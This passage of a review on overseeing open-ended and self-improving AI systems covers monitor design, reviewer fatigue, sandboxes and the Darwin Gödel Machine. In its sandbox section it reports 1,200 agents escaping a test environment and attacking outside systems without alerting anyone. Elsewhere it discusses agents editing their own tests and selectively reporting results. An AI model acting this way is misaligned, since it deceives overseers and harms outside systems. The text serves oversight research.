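If the first condition fails, the system is no longer open-ended for its human observers. Forgetting alone can cause this. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading increasingly complex Wikipedia articles. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, so having read more articles no longer helps. An AI system with a larger memory could keep learning from the same articles. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues insist that human observers take priority in matters of safety.

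Overseers can test how well they understand an open-ended system by predicting how its artifacts will behave. One group of reviewers could study an artifact's lineage while another saw only the artifact, and both could then predict whether it would request network access or fail on a new task. If the first group's predictions were no more accurate, studying the lineage would no longer be giving reviewers the understanding they needed.

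To keep people informed, Hughes and colleagues suggest using AI to explain the system's behaviour, or building systems whose goals include teaching their observers. The explanations would have to become more sophisticated as the system does, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge is a sizeable challenge.

The second condition requires a way to choose which artifacts people see. Woolley and Stanley's program simply put the most novel robots on the first page. But an important artifact, such as a one-line change to an agent's permissions, can look ordinary. A better selection would include the most surprising artifacts, those with unusually many descendants and those that affect permissions. It would also include a random sample, because people can't otherwise find out what the selection rule overlooks.

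### The burden of review

If a system produces 10,000 artifacts a day and a person takes two minutes to judge each one, full review takes 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If an automatic screen passes on only the most suspicious 1 per cent, reviewing the remaining 100 artifacts takes 3.3 hours.

But if 20 of each day's artifacts are harmful and the screen catches 90 per cent of them, two get through every day, or 730 in a year. Each can enter the archive and have descendants.

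To keep the workload this low, the screen must also rarely flag harmless artifacts. Of the 100 artifacts it passes on, 18 are harmful and 82 are false alarms, so it wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of all harmless artifacts. If it flagged 5 per cent of them, people would have to review 517 artifacts, which would take about 17 hours.

Random checks are a slow way to find harmful artifacts that the screen missed. Reviewing 100 of the 9,900 unflagged artifacts each day would double the workload and have only a 2 per cent daily chance of including either of the two harmful ones. Reaching a 95 per cent chance of finding even one would take 148 days, and by then the screen would have missed almost 300.

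Reviewers wouldn't notice a failing screen from their workload either. If the share of harmful artifacts the screen caught fell from 90 to 70 per cent, six would get through each day instead of two, but the reviewers would still have 96 artifacts to check instead of 100.

### Review in layers

Sheth and colleagues propose arranging supervision in layers. Cheap monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable and more expensive supervisors, which may be AI systems or people.

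A supervisor who receives only flagged cases can't catch what the first monitor missed, so that monitor should have a low threshold for flagging. In the example, it could flag 1,000 artifacts, including 99 per cent of the harmful ones. A stronger model could then choose 100 of these for human review, including 95 per cent of the harmful ones among the 1,000. About 1.2 harmful artifacts would get through each day instead of two, and people would still spend 3.3 hours on review.

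There is some evidence that layered oversight helps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which safety improved when researchers used a weaker but trusted model and a limited number of human audits to oversee a stronger, untrusted model.

However, adding human review does not always improve decisions. Li and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone. People who check AI output sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one. In the example, reviewers might release some of the 18 harmful artifacts that the screen had caught, so overseers need to measure the error rate of the screen and reviewers together.

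### When the overseer drifts

Even a screen that never changes can become less effective, because it influences which artifacts have descendants. Suppose 18 of 20 harmful artifacts are of an obvious kind that the screen always catches, and the other two are of a subtle kind that it never catches. Its catch rate starts at 90 per cent. But only the subtle kind enters the archive and reproduces, so it will probably make up a growing share of the harmful artifacts, and the catch rate will fall.

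Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system and learn to recognise new classes of artifact. These overseers might also be open-ended, and they too could drift. If an overseer learns what is normal from the artifacts it has already accepted, accepting each slightly riskier artifact makes it more likely to accept the next one. The overseer could then keep accepting the system's artifacts while both moved away from what people had approved.

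Adding more monitors doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same information. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. In their example, a bibliography entry for a nonexistent paper can look exactly like a real one, and only a search of the literature will expose it. About one in 277 biomedical papers cited a nonexistent work in early 2026.

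An evolving overseer needs a similar outside reference. People could judge a fixed set of artifacts, keep it out of the overseer's training, and test each new version of the overseer on it before replacing the old one. A changed verdict might reflect something the overseer had learned, but people would have to approve the change. Because a fixed set can't cover new kinds of artifact, people would also have to judge a fresh sample regularly.

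Sheth and colleagues warn that long exposure to a system's output may also change human overseers' values, so that people adapt to the system instead of the system adapting to them. A simple check would be to mix old cases in with new ones and see whether reviewers now accept what they used to reject. The results would need careful interpretation, since interactive evolution is useful because people are free to change their minds.

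### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. In the short term, users who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely. Over time, they lose skills because the agent does the work that used to give them practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over in rare emergencies as the machine becomes able to do more.

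Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident plans that are easy to skim, so training would produce more such plans, which would encourage even less careful review.

The evidence is strongest for fatigue and shortcuts. People who supervise coding agents describe the work as numbing, and experienced developers often assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from research into other kinds of automation and from early studies of language models. One of these studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a model's help, which is only indirect evidence of how well someone detects errors. A more direct test would compare how many planted errors the same reviewers caught before and after months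 of supervising agents. The training loop is still a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate documents, whereas people using an agent have to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They also expect agents to improve too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to think adapting will be harder this time, but they do not show that people will fail to adapt.

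Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that people rarely study explanations in detail and that an explanation can increase misplaced trust. The same problem affects Hughes and colleagues' proposal to have AI explain a system's artifacts. If an explanation makes reviewers more confident but no better at predicting what an artifact will do, it hasn't improved their understanding.

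Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies including breaks, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still alert.

Reliable tests of this kind take time. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Catching 180 of 200 narrows the range to between about 85 and 94 per cent. At two minutes each, those 200 tests take 6.7 hours, twice as long as the daily review in the earlier example. Planted errors also cover only problems that somebody has already thought of. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

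Reviewers of an open-ended system need to maintain their skills, and they also need time to study the new artifacts it produces. Even an expert whose skills never declined could fall behind as the artifacts changed.

### Is human judgement indispensable?

Li and colleagues call human judgement an "ineliminable structural requirement" for AI systems that serve human purposes, which is a stronger position than recommending human oversight. Their argument combines a claim about information with a claim about authority.

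A system's own record can't always show whether it has drifted. The proof of this is sound, but it doesn't establish that a person has to supply the missing information. For example, a literature database can expose a false reference, and a sensor can show whether a robot has reached its destination. Li and colleagues accept that much of this checking can be automatic.

The need for people comes from Li and colleagues' claim that only people or institutions may set and revise the goals of a system that serves them. This is a claim about who should have authority, not a mathematical result, and a machine could still set its own goals. Li and colleagues leave open whether the goals of the people in charge are legitimate, which they say society has to judge.

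Li and colleagues' formal account of drift assumes that somebody has already authorised a goal. They treat work such as setting research agendas separately, because its goal is still under discussion. For that work, they recommend that AI offer analysis and advice while people decide. So overseers can learn little from the theorem about the most open-ended work unless they apply it to something fixed, such as written limits on what the system may do.

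Li and colleagues also calculate how often to check a long task. They divide the task into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits, tests and retries. If each unit has at least a probability $p$ of being correct when all earlier units were, then $L$ units in a row are all correct with probability at least $p^L$. To keep this above a target $\tau$, the checks can be at most

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

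units apart, where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the limit is 13 units. If unfamiliar work lowers $p$ to 0.90, it falls to 6, so an open-ended system may need more frequent checks as it moves away from what it has done before.

The model does not show that frequent checks are better than a single check at the end. Li and colleagues assume that a check corrects a faulty result 99 per cent of the time. For a task of 100 units, their upper bound on the chance that at least one check leaves an error is 3.8 per cent with eight checks and 1.0 per cent with a single final check. This comparison understates the benefit of frequent checks, because a later check might repair an error that an earlier one missed. The model also assumes that correcting 100 units of work is as easy as correcting 13. If the final check succeeded only 90 per cent of the time because errors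 had accumulated, its bound would rise to 9.9 per cent. Early checks are also necessary before irreversible actions. Li and colleagues leave open whether intermediate checks are worth the resources they require.

### Who sets the research agenda

At the leading AI laboratories, people still officially decide what to research. OpenAI says its staff choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

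Agents nevertheless do a large and growing share of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a ratio that had been below one until June. OpenAI also reports that very little of the text the agents produce is high-level planning. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

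These figures come from OpenAI itself, which used an AI classifier to assess the tasks, and they are only rough evidence of human control. The amount of text is a poor measure of influence because a one-sentence recommendation can redirect weeks of work. An intervention could have been anything from a change of direction to a small correction.

Agents can also shape an agenda without setting it. If an agent runs ten experiments and reports only the two it rates as promising, the researchers choose between those two. They keep the authority to decide, but the agent has narrowed their options. Hughes and colleagues' second condition applies here too, since the researchers need to hear about any important result among the other eight.

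Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. According to Sarma and colleagues, there is no systematic reporting on how much research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Laboratories could record who proposed each experiment, which alternatives the decision-makers saw and who approved it. Such records would show whether people were still choosing the direction of research or mostly approving what agents suggested.

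## Limiting what the system can generate

Designers often limit an open-ended system unintentionally by giving it a finite set of tasks. Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's plateau after a month of training to both the task space and the size of the agent's neural network, since enlarging either let the agent cope with a wider range of environments. They expect that with ten times the computing power, AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended. POET must also stop being open-ended once its walkers can cross every terrain its fixed set of parameters allows.

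A finite task space gives overseers little protection. Someone who spent one second on each of AdA's 25 billion task variants would need almost 800 years to see them all. The number of possible outputs is also a poor measure of their danger. A system with only two actions could do serious damage if one of them deleted a hospital's records. AdA and POET are safe mainly because they act only in simulation.

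Researchers are also trying to remove this limit. Enhanced POET loosened it with more varied terrain. Hughes and colleagues suggest letting agents practise on the internet or in worlds simulated by video models. They also cite a condition that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 for open-ended evolution: the way a system encodes its artifacts must not limit how complex they can become. If a system met this condition, its overseers would have to set any limit on complexity deliberately.

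### Pass marks that include safety

Minimal criterion coevolution keeps a maze solver if it solves at least one maze. Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into such methods. To enter the archive, a program might have to finish its task and avoid contacting any outside computer.

A limit on harm is stricter than a penalty for harm, because under a penalty, enough novelty can make up for any amount of harm. Suppose a search scores each artifact by its novelty minus twice its harm. An artifact with a novelty of 10 and a harm of 3 scores 4, which beats a harmless artifact with a novelty of 3. If the search instead rejected everything with a harm above 1, it would discard the first artifact however novel it was.

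*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* describes a search that rewarded surprising computer-game weapons but required them to meet constraints on balance and effectiveness. Game designers know what they want from a balanced weapon, but it is harder to write a safety test for a kind of artifact that nobody has seen yet.

A pass mark can also remove stepping stones to better designs. For example, a fast robot that keeps falling over would fail, but its descendants might have been both fast and stable. Overseers could keep such robots in a separate archive and breed them only in simulation.

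A more serious weakness is that the search must run an artifact to find out whether it passes, and running it can cause harm. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) explains that this problem remains even if the scoring function identifies every unacceptable side effect, because an agent may take catastrophic actions before it learns to avoid them. The paper suggests that safe exploration may be impossible without some human oversight.

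### Exploring near known-safe behaviour

To avoid harmful trials, the system has to estimate an artifact's safety before running it. Sheth and colleagues propose restricting exploration to a small neighbourhood around behaviour that is known to be safe. Among the methods they cite are confidence bounds based on Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that predicts the safety of an untested artifact from the results of similar ones. In a simple version, the system tries artifact $x$ only if

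$$\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x) \ge s,$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted safety score, $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, $\beta$ sets how cautious the system is, and $s$ is the lowest acceptable score. Take $\beta = 2$ and $s = 0.6$, and imagine two artifacts with a predicted score of 0.9. One closely resembles tested artifacts and has an uncertainty of 0.1, so its cautious estimate is 0.7 and the system tries it. The other is less familiar and has an uncertainty of 0.2, so its cautious estimate is 0.5 and it has to wait. Each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar artifacts, which lets the explored region grow.

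This works only if similar artifacts are about equally safe. That assumption is reasonable for a robot's walking speed, but changing one character in a program can make it delete the wrong folder. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate novelty and risk in complex domains, though their estimates are sometimes wrong.

The neighbourhood also needs a fixed centre, because small changes can add up. If each artifact may differ from its parent by at most 0.1 on some scale, a lineage can be 5 away from its starting point after 50 steps. Steps in random directions would partly cancel out, typically leaving the lineage only about 0.7 away. But novelty search rewards artifacts for being far from earlier ones, so it tends to push a lineage outwards, closer to the maximum of 5.

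Measuring the distance from the original safe artifacts prevents this. However, the system may then fill the permitted region and run out of new things to produce, just as POET runs out of terrain. Overseers can let the region grow by approving some artifacts at its edge as new anchors, but every approval is a chance to make a mistake. If each one is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of no error in 100 approvals is

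$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If each approval independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, at least one error is more likely than not by the 69th approval. For a 95 per cent chance of getting all 100 right, the error rate per approval could be no higher than about 0.05 per cent.

One wrong approval can lead to many others, since later artifacts will pass review because they resemble the unsafe one. Requiring two reviewers to agree would raise the chance of no error in 100 approvals to 99 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But two reviewers who read the same misleading report will often make the same mistake. Overseers should therefore record which anchor justified each approval, so that they can withdraw everything that depended on an anchor if it turns out to be unsafe.

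### Budgets on change and complexity

Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets that limit how complex an artifact may be or how much it may differ from the previous one. The main purpose is to keep artifacts simple enough for people to review. A coding agent, for example, might be allowed to change at most 200 lines of its own code per version.

A budget for each step has the same weakness as a moving anchor, since an agent can make a large change through many small ones. Overseers can add a cumulative budget, measured from the last version that people reviewed thoroughly. If that budget is 1, a lineage that moves steadily outwards by 0.1 per step needs a review every ten steps. A lineage that keeps returning to familiar designs may never need one, so reviewers spend their time on the lineages that have changed most.

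However, the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. A thousand-line change may only improve a program's layout, and a single changed line can give an agent access to the internet, so changes to permissions need their own limit.

A permanent cap on complexity also conflicts with Soros and Stanley's condition for open-ended evolution, so an overseer who wants the system to stay open-ended has to raise the cap from time to time. One way to decide when is to check whether reviewers can still predict how the most complex artifacts will behave.

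### Fixed rules

Some rules should hold whatever the system discovers. Sheth and colleagues suggest stating them as general principles and having language models reason about whether an action complies. They acknowledge that rules cannot cover every kind of unsafe behaviour.

A broad principle such as "do not endanger people" covers cases that nobody foresaw, but it requires interpretation. If a language model interprets it and misses one violation in 1,000, a system that attempts 10,000 violations will succeed about ten times. For the most serious harms, it therefore helps to add narrow rules that a program can enforce, such as a block on network connections. These rules need no interpretation, though they stop only what their writers anticipated.

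### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what artifacts can affect. The system can still generate anything inside it, so a sandbox interferes less with open-endedness than the other limits do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, run in a sandbox.

Isolation can fail. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes how more than 1,200 AI agents escaped from a developer's test environment in 2026, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems. They were trying to pass a test they expected to fail otherwise. No agent alerted a researcher, and the developer noticed only after one of the targets, another AI company, had begun tracking the attack. These agents had a fixed goal, so the incident is not evidence about open-ended systems in particular. But a system that rewards new behaviour may try more ways of interacting with its sandbox,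 and so may be more likely to find a gap.

A sandbox also cannot protect anything that people put inside it. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the next generation of AI systems without breaking out of the sandbox.

Artifacts must leave the sandbox before anyone can use them, and good behaviour inside it may not carry over. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures to arise when agents move from simulation to the real world. They suggest checking for these failures inexpensively by training agents in one simulation and testing them in a more accurate one. For POET, this could mean changing some physical constants or rebuilding the obstacle courses in a more realistic physics engine. They acknowledge that moving between simulations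 does not fully represent the move to reality. The test can still reveal problems, since a walker that falls over when gravity is slightly stronger is clearly not ready to control a physical robot.

### Caps on computing power

A cap on computing power limits how many artifacts the system can try. If each artifact has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing serious harm, a run of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of causing it at least once, and a run of 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance.

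A cap on computing power doesn't make any single artifact safer, and it limits the system less as the system gets more efficient. A system that learned to generate each artifact with a tenth of the computing power could generate ten times as many under the same cap. Overseers can also limit the number of artifacts directly.

Caps are easier to justify as a way to control costs. Sheth and colleagues recommend adaptive limits on resources because an open-ended run may use a lot of computing power and produce nothing useful. But a low cap could have ended FunSearch's long run before it found its packing rule. Overseers could release computing power in stages, so that people have time to review what the system has produced for safety before each stage.

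### Finding good artifacts without finding bad ones

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark to measure how well such limits work. They call the problem selective discovery, which means finding desirable artifacts without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. The benchmark uses the Innovation Engine, the experiment with evolved pictures. It runs MAP-Elites with an archive in which each cell, or niche, stands for a kind of object. An image-recognition network scores how strongly a picture resembles that object.

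Researchers would give the search a list of desired niches $D$ and a list of forbidden niches $U$. The search could choose which pictures to breed from. If $s_n$ is the highest score that any picture reached in niche $n$ during the run, the search succeeds if

$$s_d \ge \theta \ \text{ for every } d \in D \quad\text{and}\quad s_u < \phi \ \text{ for every } u \in U,$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are thresholds that the researchers set in advance. Because $s_n$ covers the whole run, deleting a forbidden picture afterwards would not help.

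Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the search might use similarities in meaning between niches. If the desired pictures were musical instruments and the forbidden ones were weapons, the search could avoid breeding from pictures that looked a little like rifles. But a picture of a long metal tube, which looks a little like a rifle, might also be a stepping stone to a flute. Since the Innovation Engine's pictures often had ancestors that looked nothing like them, similarity may not reliably predict what a lineage will produce. The benchmark would show how often this strategy fails and how much computing power it uses.

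To be 95 per cent confident that a method fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, researchers would need to do 299 runs and find no forbidden picture in any of them. They can do that many in a simulation that makes pictures, where failures are harmless.

A simpler version for novelty search requires a robot to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

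No one appears to have published results for either version. *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022), a study of reinforcement learning with safety constraints, comes close because it also uses MAP-Elites. Its version of the algorithm runs every new policy on the real system before deciding whether to store it. In selective discovery, a policy that crashed during such a run would already count as a failure. A search could avoid some of these failures by first trying policies in a learned model of the environment, if the model predicted crashes reliably. But a safety-constrained controller does not have to fill desired niches while avoiding forbidden ones, so good results for it would not show whether selective discovery is possible.

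### Testing for new abilities

Limits can become outdated when a system gains an ability that its overseers did not expect. A rule against sending emails does little to restrain an agent that has learned to post messages on websites. Overseers need to find such abilities soon after they appear, but a fixed set of tests covers only the abilities its designers thought of.

In 2025, Lu, Hu and Clune proposed a method called Automated Capability Discovery, in which one language model acts as a scientist and invents tasks to find out what another model can do. An overseer could adapt the idea to an open-ended system as follows:

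1. Freeze each new version of the agent and run it in a sandbox.
2. Have a separate model invent tasks that differ from those in the existing tests.
3. Give the same tasks to the new version and its parent.
4. Repeat the tasks on which the new version did better, to rule out luck.
5. Show people any new ability that could help the agent get around a limit, and test all its descendants for that ability.

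The repetition matters because making so many comparisons produces false alarms. Even if the two versions were equally able, a 5 per cent chance of one appearing better by luck on each task would produce about 50 apparent new abilities across 1,000 tasks.

Testing can miss a dangerous ability if the system succeeds only rarely. If an agent can break into a computer in 5 per cent of its attempts, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten attempts will all fail. A single success may be enough to cause harm, so an average score close to zero does not show that the agent is safe.

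The model that invents the tasks also has blind spots, so overseers who find no new abilities can never conclude that there are none.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses quality-diversity methods to find inputs that make a trained policy fail. An ordinary search may find many versions of the same fault, but a quality-diversity search can find inputs that cause different faults, such as a robot tripping, freezing or turning the wrong way. This gives an overseer a better idea of which limits the policy needs.

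Sheth and colleagues add that such tests should cover the whole open-ended process, not just one version. They suggest benchmarks that become harder as the system improves, and environments designed to encourage it to generate unsafe artifacts. Tests in these environments should run in a sandbox, because they succeed when the system produces something dangerous.

### Thresholds for self-improving systems

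A system that gains new abilities may also become better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Yudkowsky, who distinguished changes that only make a system better at its tasks from recursive self-improvement, which increases its capacity to improve. Several proposals from 2026 try to identify when recursive self-improvement calls for a stronger response.

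*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proposes an "introspection threshold", the capacity for self-reference that a system needs for its attempts at improvement to build on one another instead of making it worse.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) focuses on what a coding system can reach by rewriting itself. It treats the system as a pair $(W, C)$, where $W$ is the language model's fixed parameters and $C$ is everything around the model, such as its prompts, tools and verifiers. The system's improvement eventually levels off if the class of solutions it can reach stays the same, but if changes to $C$ enlarge that class, progress can come in jumps and might run away. Freezing the model is therefore not enough to show that progress will be gradual.

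The distinction is similar to the one between the original POET, with its fixed set of terrains, and a version that could keep adding new kinds of terrain. Overseers can require approval for any change that adds a tool, an information source or a new way of checking results. It is harder to confirm that the reachable class is fixed, because a system may find an unexpected use for a tool it already has. A system with frozen parameters must also reach a ceiling on its improvement, according to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, but that ceiling may not be low enough to be safe.

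*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. In a simplified version, a reproduction number of $R$ means that each unit of improvement leads to $R$ further units in the next round. Above 1, improvement amplifies itself. Below 1, the effect of one initial unit dies away, but the total is still

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

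The total is 2 units if $R$ is 0.5 and 10 units if $R$ is 0.9. An overseer who waited for $R$ to pass 1 could therefore miss a large gain in ability. The paper's simulations, which allow the reproduction number to change over time, support this warning. They also show that a brief period above 1 can leave a system permanently further ahead than it would otherwise have been.

AI companies need thresholds they can apply to real data. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an article by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" and that Anthropic has said it may soon meet that threshold. A study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March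 2024 and October 2025.

A doubled rate does not show how much AI contributed to the acceleration. Sceptics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster, and that the company had removed a lot of data from the public report. If the extra computing power alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, and the effects multiply, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.3. Outsiders cannot make this correction without the data.

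The article also argues that people should worry about giving up practical control over AI development, which is different from using AI to help with research. Overseers need to monitor control as well as speed, because a threshold based only on speed could flag a laboratory whose staff still made every important decision and miss a slower one that let an agent decide everything.

In 2024, scientists proposed a red line under which no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. As worded, the red line would allow a person to approve 500 changes an hour without reading them.

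The Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), says there are still no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development. Conitzer, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), argues that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes. He also analyses the decision as a game in which two parties each choose whether to start. A threshold that one laboratory adopts alone may not last if it expects a competitor to continue.

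### Can a system be fast, novel and safe?

Sheth and colleagues claim that limits always involve a trade-off. In their view, an open-ended system cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety together, and improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They call this trade-off structural but do not prove it.

Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 entries, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This fits the claim, but they don't compare it with a registry that grew more slowly. The same developers might have produced as many vulnerabilities per skill if they had taken two years.

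A weaker version of the claim is true by definition. If $X$ is the set of everything a system could generate, $S$ is the part that its limits allow, and $f$ measures the value of an artifact without regard to safety, then

$$\max_{x \in S} f(x) \le \max_{x \in X} f(x).$$

Filtering what a system can generate can't improve the best artifact available to it. But a real search has limited time and rarely finds the best artifact, with or without a filter, so a filter can help by directing the search away from unproductive areas. OMNI's filter did this and increased the number of tasks an agent learned. It removed boring tasks, not dangerous ones, so the result shows only that restricting a search can make it more productive.

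Safety limits can have the same effect when accidents cause long delays. For example, a robot might test 1,000 behaviours at one minute each and crash in 20 of them, with each crash taking five hours to repair. The experiment would take 7,000 minutes. If a safety check adds a minute to every test but prevents 18 of the crashes, the experiment takes 2,600 minutes. It is faster and safer, and it loses little novelty if the robot would have learned almost nothing from the crashes. Improving two of the three qualities therefore does not always make the third worse.

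There is a trade-off between novelty and careful review when the system is already efficient and is limited by a scarce resource, such as review time. Suppose reviewers have 480 minutes a day, and a reliable judgement takes 2 minutes for a familiar artifact and 20 minutes for a very novel one. They can reliably judge 240 familiar artifacts or 24 very novel ones a day. If the system produces more novel artifacts than that, reviewers have to check them less carefully. A tool that halved the review time without causing more errors would double both numbers, so the limit depends on the tools and staff available.

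More usefully, Sheth and colleagues say that the right balance between safety and exploration depends on the application and that designers should state it openly. Art and games can tolerate weaker safety guarantees for more creative exploration. Drug discovery may call for slower exploration and more conservative novelty.

### Objections to limits

Some researchers doubt that open-ended systems need imposed limits, because groups of agents may learn to cooperate by themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in controlled experiments is not evidence of safety and that groups can also amplify failures. The agents that escaped from their test environment in 2026 coordinated with one another to attack outside systems.

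Others see open-ended methods mainly as a way to make AI safer, because these methods can generate varied and difficult tests. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say the risks still need to be studied. The two positions are compatible, since an overseer can use a quality-diversity search to find faults in a robot and still keep that search in a sandbox.

The most sceptical view is that safety measures for open-ended systems will either fail or restrict the systems so much that they lose their value. Too much caution could also delay useful discoveries. Sheth and colleagues answer that they do not want to constrain development broadly, and that studying risks early could prevent excessive regulation later. This addresses the worry about restrictions but not the possibility that the measures will fail. It is also in some tension with their statement elsewhere that the risks must be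 dealt with before further development.

Experiments could test whether open-ended systems can be steered. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest varying the selection pressures and other conditions widely to look for changes that reliably alter what a system produces. They also propose training a controller that receives an exact description of the ideal objective and chooses the explicit incentives most likely to achieve it. Because the controller would have this description, a failure could not be due to a badly stated goal. A success would show that steering is possible at least in a simple world.

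Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society where research is free with one where a central agency controls both what scientists study and what they share. Overseers can restrict these two things separately. Computer security researchers, for example, look for weaknesses freely but try to disclose them responsibly. Researchers who work on defences against biological weapons must also decide which experiments are responsible to conduct. The comparison is a metaphor rather than a study, and Ecoffet and colleagues warn that lessons from human institutions may not carry over to computer systems.

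Overseers could let an open-ended system explore freely in a sandbox, as in computer security, and release its artifacts only after review. This works well for a robot controller, which can do no physical harm until somebody installs it in a robot. It works much less well for a system that searches for toxic chemicals, because a stolen archive of its results could be enough to cause harm. Overseers of such a system also have to limit what it searches for.

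## Systems that change their own code, tasks or checks

A safety review covers only the version of a system that the reviewers examined. If reviewers approve version 12 of a coding agent that can rewrite itself, and version 12 then writes version 13, their approval does not cover the new code. If the agent can also edit the test that version 12 passed, version 13 may pass only because the agent changed the test.

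The difficulty of overseeing a system that modifies itself depends on what it can change. If it can change only the code it uses to solve tasks, overseers can repeat the same test on every version. If it can also rewrite the procedure that produces its changes, its past changes become less useful for predicting its next ones. If it can influence the test, overseers can no longer rely on its scores.

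### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its agent consists of a language model with fixed parameters and the code that controls how the model reads files, edits them and runs commands. The agent can edit all of that code.

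The system starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have a separate language model read the log of a task that the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent write that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

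The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that the agent solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen. This gives weak variants a chance to prove themselves as stepping stones.

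On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is fairer because the search picked the best agent partly for doing well on those 50 tasks. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

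Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

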